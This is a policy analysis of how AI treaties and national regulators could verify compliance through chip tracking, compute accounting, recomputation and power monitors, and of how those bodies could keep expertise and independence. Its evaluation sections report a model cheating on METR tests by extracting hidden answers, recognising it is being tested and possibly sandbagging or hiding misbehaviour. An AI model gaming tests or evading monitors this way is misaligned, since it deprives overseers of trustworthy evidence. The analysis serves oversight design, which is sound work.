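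One of the two-country arrangements began under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections lasted 13 years. Mutual inspection of this kind would be hard to organise among a hundred countries, and a neutral organisation's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The study sees a strong precedent for institutional inspectors in a worldwide AI treaty. The figures support a slightly weaker claim, since countries still inspected one another in slightly more than half of the multilateral cases.

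Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other. The study also found that all ten clauses forbidding interference with satellites and other national surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-country treaties. The draft AI treaty contains both kinds of clause, which would be unusual outside a two-country treaty, but the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force, also protects national surveillance.

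Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with three layers. It would first monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing continuously, then send inspectors to a site if something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because countries rarely demand an inspection of a state with a powerful protector. The draft treaty's majority vote avoids a formal veto, but council members might still be afraid to offend a large country. An automatic trigger would spare them that decision, although false alarms would send inspectors into sensitive sites unnecessarily.

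The study came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and it counts what treaties provided for, not whether they worked. It also lists three ways AI differs from older weapons. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have remained largely in place since 1997, but AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

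### Pacing instead of halting

The United States and China could also agree to slow AI development without halting it. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants an enforceable and verifiable deal between the two countries, but did not endorse the Sanders-Casar ban.

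Their governments are at an earlier stage. In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Three days later, after his summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. An incident channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion if the victim were Chinese, but it does not limit what either country may train.

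A pacing agreement might cap the computing power each country uses for training, or make developers wait between one generation of models and the next, as Amodei suggests for American companies. Each government would need a national authority to enforce the rule and a way to check the other's compliance. With only two countries involved, they could inspect each other, as at Votkinsk, without first creating a world agency.

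Pacing would be easier to accept because both countries could keep developing AI and neither would have to stop while it was behind, but it might be harder to enforce. Very large training runs would be illegal under the draft treaty unless the agency had made an exception, so any that inspectors found would usually be a violation. Under a pacing agreement, both countries would keep training frontier models in enormous data centres, and a country could hide extra training among the permitted runs. Inspectors would have to work out whether each run stayed within the cap.

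The treaty's drafters considered intermediate steps, such as building the ability to halt AI development without halting it yet. They do not recommend waiting, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Governments that are not convinced could still sensibly start by registering chips and exchanging inspectors, since either a slowdown or a halt would require both measures.

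### Refusal, excessive power and the difference from uranium

The most obvious objection is that rivals may refuse to join, or may sign and cheat. Supporters can point out that very few factories make the most advanced chips, so a coalition that controlled those factories could deny chips to countries outside it. The draft would do so, which gives countries a reason to join but also gives those that stay out a reason to build their own chip industry, so the pressure to join might weaken over time.

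Whether members cheat depends on what they think they could gain. Suppose a government values a successful secret training run at 10 and expects to lose 30 if inspectors catch it. A 25% chance of detection makes the expected gain and loss equal, at 7.5 each, so anything higher should deter it. If the government thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world and values success at 1,000, the chance of detection has to exceed about 97%. A government that expects superintelligence to kill its own people as well would not want the run to succeed. An imperfect inspectorate could therefore enforce a halt among governments that share the drafters' fears, but probably not among governments that see AI as a race to win, as Trump did in his speech.

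An American pause without a treaty is harder to defend, because foreign developers could use it to catch up. Congress could make the pause depend on China accepting a similar limit and letting inspectors check it. This would protect the American lead, but if each country waited for the other to go first, neither would pause.

The authority would also be very powerful. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, accepts that the dangers Sanders and Casar describe should be taken seriously, but warns that a cabinet department that controls which models proceed could be politicised. A fixed threshold leaves officials less room for favouritism than a vague test of safety, but the department would still grant charters, write the rules and decide which capabilities were too dangerous.

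The problem is more serious with the treaty's research controls, which would let officials track scientists who had broken no law and would ban some teaching and publication. In the United States, this would invite a First Amendment challenge. The drafters cite a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy was constitutional. Regulating only chips and training runs would intrude much less on individuals, but without research controls those limits would gradually lose their effect.

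This happens because the computing power needed to train a given model can halve when someone finds a better method, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed to a third every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without crossing the draft's limit. The director-general could lower the limit at once for 30 days, and a majority of the council could make the change last. But each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under supervision and give inspectors more sites to visit.

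## Can the body see what it has to verify?

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre today if the operator lets them in. They have a harder time establishing what those chips computed, and it is harder still to show that nobody is running other chips somewhere else. Research leaves fewer traces than training. Tests of a finished model can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. A domestic regulator has an easier job than inspectors under a treaty, because it oversees a few known companies that it can punish for lying. Treaty inspectors have to allow for governments that hide whole sites.

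### From counting chips to checking a training run

Large training runs are the easiest activity to verify because they need so many chips. Inspectors would count the chips, confirm where they are, and collect records of what each one did. They would then repeat part of the recorded work to check whether the records were true, and search the site if they found a discrepancy.

An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its full speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, training a model with 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, takes about 289,000 chip-days. A developer could do this with 10,000 chips in about 29 days.

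Inspectors can use the same arithmetic to estimate the most computation an operator could be hiding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm how the operator used 290,000 of them, the other 10,000 are enough for about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 3.5% of the threshold. Inspectors would also have to add up the unconfirmed chip-days across months, because an operator can pause a training run and continue it later. At this rate, they would be enough for a run that reaches the threshold after about 29 months.

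The body could count chips through visits, sales records and cameras, without new technology. It could also check a chip's rough location remotely by having the chip answer coded messages from servers at known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a software version of this check would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. That version would be only as reliable as the chip's protection of the secret key it uses to sign its answers.

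### Chips that nobody has declared

Accounting for declared chips is of limited use if a developer also has undeclared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an international limit into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to those sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training runs get smaller. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them.

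Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for the 29-day training run.

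Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size but missed all the smaller ones in its sample, which look more like ordinary commercial buildings. This is a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but nobody had tried to disguise the data centres in the sample. If a government tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

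A domestic regulator would be better placed than a treaty body to find hidden chips, because it could demand sales records and electricity bills. An American company would also have trouble hiding a large data centre from its own builders, suppliers and staff. The risk of hidden chips is therefore a serious objection to relying on a treaty, but a fairly weak one to regulating the leading American developers.

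### Checking what the chips did

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari considers these records usable now, although they don't cover developers that own their data centres, and a customer can split its work among several providers. Governments have so far relied mainly on what developers tell them. Ansari finds that none of the EU, Britain and the United States has set up an independent technical way to check a developer's figure for training compute.

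Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer would regularly save a copy of the model, along with the code and data used since the last copy. It would give the inspectors a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors would later choose some intervals between copies at random, load the earlier copy of the model, repeat the training steps, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy.

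The two results may differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because different chips and software round numbers differently. The procedure in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore uses hashes to confirm the data but allows small numerical differences when checking the computation. Inspectors can check each block of work separately, so they can check many at once. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact replay is hard to combine with the shortcuts developers use to speed up training. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a run without repeating it, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

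Random checks are good at catching widespread falsification. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. The chance would be only about 6% if it had falsified one in a thousand. Verifying a rule that a developer could break in a few short intervals would therefore take many more checks or another kind of evidence.

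Repeating the work also means handling the developer's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rival countries build and guard a neutral data centre together. Each country would send encrypted files there, the computers would run the agreed checks, and only the results would leave. Nobody has built such a centre. A domestic regulator could manage with something simpler, such as a secure room on the developer's premises, as long as the inspectors controlled the computers in it.

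Recomputation can confirm a declared run, but it doesn't reveal undeclared work on the same chips. To detect that work, inspectors could measure the chips from outside. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar.

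The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier detectors, fitted to examples of training, were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but one caught only 43% of a kind of disguised training that its designers hadn't prepared it for.

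Kimpson's results are promising, but they come from a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. He did not test the monitor against an operator who studied it and adapted to it. The method also depends on the original recordings of permitted work. Inspectors will notice if they leave something out, because the monitor will raise constant false alarms. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson found that running some known training past the monitor exposes some of these failures but not all. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recordings closely.

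### How a fixed threshold wears away

Better methods would undermine a threshold in domestic law as well as a treaty's training limit. The table applies the same threefold yearly gain to the 10^25 run.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 289,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 96,000 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 32,000 | 1,100 |
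| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10,700 | 370 |

After one year, the developer no longer needs a data centre big enough for satellites to find reliably. Its model also no longer crosses the legal threshold, so the developer wouldn't have to hide until the government lowered that threshold. Inspectors would then have to find sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

A threefold gain is at the low end of the estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which range from three to 60 times a year. With a 60-fold gain, about 170 chips would be enough after one year. A developer willing to wait could also use a small site without better methods, since 1,000 chips would complete the original run in 289 days.

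Training compute also leaves out some of what makes a model capable. A developer can improve an existing model with relatively little further training, or by running it for longer on each problem. It can also use an unreleased large model to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Ansari concludes that governments will have to keep adjusting compute limits and eventually supplement them with tests of what models can do. A threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which developers a regulator should examine first, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are.

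### How soon better tools could arrive

Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years, because armies don't want rivals to examine their equipment.

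Harack and colleagues are optimistic about data centres largely because of devices outside the chips, such as equipment that records a commitment to all the data passing between machines. The operator could later reveal the data at the neutral data centre and prove that it had not changed. They think engineers might build and install some outside devices within months, but say the network version needs more research before anyone knows what it would cost at scale.

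Changing the chips would take longer. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are. Cloud records, physical inspections, export controls and rough power monitoring are available now. Meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proofs of training and built-in off-switches all need more research. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

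*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a model used less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. Trying to open the case would erase its secret keys. The group is confident that some version would work, but warns that early versions might have to compromise on security.

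People are a quicker source of evidence than new hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six mostly independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, whereas a determined country could probably get around the technical methods until they improve. The human methods work less well when few people know about a violation or when those people are loyal, so they are better suited to a large company than to a small secret team.

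The delay matters more if some opportunities disappear in the meantime. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI. Four would be reversible, including states refusing to allow inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including further improvements in training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

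Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to advanced AI development. He concedes that nobody can yet say where the point of no return lies. That uncertainty could justify almost any precaution, but his main recommendations (tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated and developing better monitoring) would cost much less than a halt.

### Research that fits on eight chips

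Some AI research needs little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with about half of these innovations using less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 operations in total. At the speed assumed earlier, eight chips would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small in the world.

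Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need bigger clusters, where inspectors are more likely to notice them. The number of people with the right skills is also limited, and Scher puts it in the thousands or tens of thousands.

The study lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for overseeing organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not really forms of verification.

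For secret projects, Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, inspectors could work on the premises full time, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also screen a developer's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see the rest. Inspectors would need to know that the system had checked everything and that nobody had tricked it.

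Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research. If a group discovered a better training method on a few hidden chips, it would probably want to use the method on a much larger cluster. Inspectors at the large cluster could review the training code for methods they had not seen before. This would not catch a group that also had a large hidden cluster, but it would make a discovery on a few chips much less useful.

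Some of these tools would also help with less drastic rules, such as the waiting period that Amodei suggests before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Scher notes that AI companies already use automated classifiers to detect prohibited requests, so adding AI research to what they detect would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to an outsider that the classifiers covered every copy of the model.

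This may become more difficult as AI systems do more of the research. A secret project run by people needs experts, who might reveal it, whereas a project run by a capable model mostly needs chips and a copy of the model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it, and that nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A regulator that ordered a company to stop using a dangerous model would therefore have to keep monitoring the company.

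### Why a test score makes a weak legal threshold

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, so a law could instead set a threshold for what a model can do. It would then need a number that different testers could agree on. One candidate is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

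| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

If a law required special approval for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the limit under METR's usual method and above it under either alternative. Each method is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task as intended, but finding the hidden answer is also a skill, and possibly a dangerous one. A developer could ask a court to choose a different method if its model was above the limit, and a critic could do the same if the model was below it.

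METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. Experienced testers weigh several kinds of evidence in this way. A law could draw on such judgment by requiring the regulator to consider a score and explain its decision, without making the score decisive.

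### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Such a model could behave well in a safety test and badly in actual use, or deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills. Scher writes that the field lacks evaluation techniques robust to this awareness. Even when a model tries its best, testers can't currently establish an upper limit on its abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

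Tests are therefore much better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, the regulator knows that it can. A model that fails may still be able to, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools, or the model may have held back. The regulator should treat a reassuring result as only one piece of evidence in the developer's favour.

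Better hardware would solve only part of this problem. It could help confirm that the developer had submitted the right model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a protected area of a chip could run the test and check that the model's code and weights matched those in use elsewhere, without revealing either to the tester. But Petrie and colleagues say that designing evaluations that still work when a developer has trained its model to underperform is a very difficult open problem.

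For this reason testers need access to more than the finished model. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model without its usual restrictions, and information about incidents inside the company. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported its model's misbehaviour. But it said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders could tell real improvement from better concealment only with deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

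### Which designs would have covered the Hugging Face incident

METR published these findings on 26 June 2026, the day before the early alarm at OpenAI. The agents later searched for clues about scoring, which resembled the cheating METR had described. But METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, while most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model.

The incident is a useful test of the proposed designs because a body would have needed both authority over an unreleased model and a way to see what the model was doing. Chip monitors would have helped little, since a finished model taking a hacking test probably looks much the same on them as one doing ordinary work. Someone would have had to read the agents' records or hear about the alarm. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July, so an inspector who learned of the alarm at once would have had 11 days to ask questions.

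The table assumes that each design was fully in force and properly staffed by June 2026, and that the research model was above any compute threshold. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act are too undeveloped to include. A "yes" means only that the body could have looked, and it might not have understood what it saw.

| Design | Authority over the research model before the incident? | Access to the tests or the alarm? |
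|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan for CAISI | Partly, through periodic assessments of the most capable internal deployments | Only if an assessment happened to cover them |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly, through the developer's safety framework | Possibly through licensed auditors, depending on rules not yet written |
| Amodei's outline | Yes, from before training | Yes, through evaluators working inside the company |
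| ControlAI's licensing agency | Yes, through the training licence | Advance plans for managing risks; day-to-day access is unclear |
| Jayapal's federal charters | Yes, over the whole company | Yes, if inspectors asked to see them |
| American AI Security Act | Probably not, because review begins with a planned release | No for the research model; a separate review of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's Energy Department programme | Only if "deployment" includes internal testing | Code and weights on request; no clear access to live tests |
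| White House Accord | No government authority | Only through an auditor the company chose |
| Audits under California and Illinois law | Over the company's internal controls, and compulsory only in Illinois | Unlikely between yearly audits |
| Existing sector regulators | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar's department | Yes; the pause could have prevented the model's training | Unclear for tests of models that already existed |
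| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Yes; the model would have exceeded the training limit | Inspectors at the data centre, but focused on training more than on the use of existing models |

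## Can the body keep its expertise and its independence?

Even with a right to read OpenAI's test records in June 2026, an inspector would have needed the skill to see that the alarm of 27 June mattered. Most people with that skill work for frontier developers, or recently did. Some of those a public body hires will own shares in a company they are supposed to check, or hope to go back to it, but a body that hires none of them may have to accept whatever the developers tell it.

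### Staff, money and pay

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that CAISI had $10 million from Congress for the year and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. Together they make about $15 million a year, though some published figures are lower because they leave out the loan. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer at a frontier developer, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for between five and 30 people at those rates. Federal salaries are much lower, and the ordinary pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025.

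CAISI has still attracted some very skilled people. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams, whose work includes measuring how well models find and exploit software flaws, what they can do in chemical and biological design, and how easily attackers can hijack AI agents. None of the teams was hiring on 30 September 2026. The centre employs only US citizens, which rules out many researchers in the field.

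Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff in July, according to Transformer. In November, the Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the institute's annual budget. Both comparisons imply that the institute gets $80 million to $90 million a year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's total government backing at £360 million (about $480 million) in May, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million on 24 October. The institute's 2025 job advertisements offered up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below what developers pay.

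The extra staff seem to make a difference. OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This comparison may be a little unfair to CAISI, because the companies decided what to list and in June the Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its own assessments.

The European Commission counted more than 125 people in its AI Office in 2025, but many work on research funding and industrial policy. That year the office invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, including tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has by far the strongest legal right of the three offices to examine a model, so a shortage of testers there would leave the most legal power unused.

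CAISI may grow slowly. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Roll Call reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the money insufficient. He offered amendments to raise the funding to $100 million and remove the hiring cap, but withdrew both and conceded that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer reports that a House rule limits such bills to an amount set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

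### Hiring and equipping experts

Congress could let the body pay more than the ordinary federal scale, as it already does for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the bank regulators. A government office could not match a $3 million salary, but it may not need to, since some researchers will accept less money for work they think is important. A hundred technical staff, at an average of $350,000 each, would cost $35 million a year, about a third of what Obernolte's amendment would have provided.

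Secondments, in which another employer lends the body an employee for a year or two, would bring in current knowledge more quickly. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow people from universities and many nonprofits, but generally not from companies. That limit would help protect the body's independence, because an engineer on loan from a developer would know she was returning to a company the body oversees.

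The body also needs conflict-of-interest rules for staff who used to work for developers. Federal criminal law generally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so a researcher who owns Anthropic shares could not test Anthropic's models without a waiver. Assigning her to OpenAI's models would not remove the conflict, because a finding that delayed OpenAI could make her shares more valuable. She would have to sell them, which can be difficult if they do not trade on a stock exchange.

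The body might also ban testers from joining a developer for a year after they had examined its models. A long ban would put off good candidates, especially young ones who expect to change jobs often. Paying testers part of their salary during the ban would help with recruitment, and the expense would be small compared with the loss of those candidates.

Testers need computing power as well. They have to run a model many thousands of times to find rare behaviour, usually on the developer's servers. The developer can then limit the number of tests and may be able to watch them. A law could require each developer to provide a fixed amount of computing time and keep its product teams from seeing the test records. The government could also run the tests on its own machines, but it would have to hold the model weights and protect them from theft.

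A statutory right of access to models would also help with recruitment. Researchers who want to study the newest models have less reason to leave a developer for an office that may lose access next month.

### Industry money and the credit-rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors bought ratings from agencies such as Moody's. The agencies then began charging bond issuers instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

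In the 2000s banks bundled thousands of home loans into complicated bonds. A bank could ask several credit rating agencies what rating they expected to give, then hire the most generous one. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The ratings were too high partly because the banks paid for them. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and many analysts probably believed the models.

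Congress kept the payment system but tightened supervision of the rating agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office in the SEC that examines the agencies every year. Under the act's look-back rule, if an analyst leaves to work for an issuer whose bonds he helped to rate in the previous year, the agency has to check whether the move influenced the rating. Congress also told the SEC to study a system in which a neutral body would assign agencies to issuers, but the SEC did not adopt one.

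The look-back rule would suit AI auditors. It discourages a tester from doing a favour for a future employer, but it doesn't keep her out of work. However, an auditor would have to repeat her evaluation quickly, because the developer might already have released the model.

AI auditing differs from bond rating in ways that mostly make the problem worse. Enough bonds default over time for investors to learn which agency is too generous, but an AI auditor could miss a catastrophic danger for years before anything went wrong. The banks of the 2000s also had to buy ratings, because financial rules and many investors required them, while most AI developers can still do without an audit. Auditors will probably come under more financial pressure once audits are compulsory and they have a large market to compete for.

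On the other hand, some of today's AI testers are nonprofits that do not charge the developer. OpenAI pays Transluce only for computing costs, so it has less financial influence over the group than a bank had over Moody's. OpenAI can still refuse Transluce further access, though the multi-year agreements that Nguyen and colleagues propose would make this harder.

Fees required by law would remove much of the financial pressure. If an agency needed $100 million a year and there were five frontier developers, each could owe $20 million whether or not it liked the agency's findings. The agency could use this money to pay auditors and assign them to companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Companies could still lobby Congress to lower the fee, but none could withhold it to punish the agency for a report.

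Gifts from AI developers would be a poor way to fund a regulator, because a regulator that depended on them would find it hard to fine the givers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that will look for biological threats. At the exchange rate in The Star's article, that is about $267 million, or nearly 18 times CAISI's funding for 2026. The laboratory will not police AI developers, so this gift creates no obvious conflict of interest.

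### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees carry out some safety checks on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. From 2009 Boeing ran a unit of such employees under an FAA programme. Boeing appointed and paid them, but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the tail, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could make it push the nose down again and again. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

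A House committee investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. It also cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who performed these checks, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. An international review concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

In December 2020 Congress changed the system without abolishing it. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and their managers face penalties for interfering with the employees' work.

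Letting AI developers' staff certify their own companies' models would be riskier than letting Boeing's employees certify its aircraft, because the FAA could give those employees detailed safety standards that engineers had refined over decades. No comparable standards exist for frontier models. The FAA could also ground the aircraft, as it did after the second crash, whereas CAISI cannot withdraw a model.

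The comparison is weaker for embedded evaluators, who work for outside groups and do not depend on the developer for promotion. They are more like the FAA officials who relied on Boeing to tell them what had changed. OpenAI decides much of what its assessors see, so they could write an honest report about a system that later became more dangerous. A law could require developers to tell evaluators about every major change made after an assessment begins, including changes to how staff use a model internally.

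### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a nuclear power industry and to protect the public from it. The two duties conflicted whenever a safety finding threatened to slow the industry. In the mid-1960s, the AEC updated a study of what a severe reactor accident could do, but did not publish the alarming results. At hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973, engineers, including some from the AEC's own laboratories, testified that they had doubts about cooling rules the commission had defended.

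In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to another agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

The split did not immediately change how the regulators thought. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Many of its staff had come from the AEC and kept their old habits.

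CAISI, the British institute and the EU's AI Office all belong to larger organisations that promote AI. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact in the US government. The AI Office supports European AI companies and enforces the AI Act against them. Britain's institute belongs to the department responsible for the growth of the technology industry. The risk to independence is smallest for an office that only tests, because it does not have to choose between a company's launch and the public's safety. The risk would grow if Congress gave CAISI the power to block models and left it in the Commerce Department. The House bill would require a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, though possibly only to another part of Commerce. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the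 Defense Department).

Splitting expertise between two agencies would be harder for AI than it was for nuclear power. The AEC owned laboratories and had trained many of the country's nuclear engineers, so Congress could divide it and still have experts on both sides. CAISI has only six small teams, so a new regulator would have to take some of them or compete with CAISI for the same people.

### Pressure from the White House

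Unlike these three histories, CAISI's past year was mainly a case of political leaders putting pressure on technical staff. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

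In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports this, citing The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

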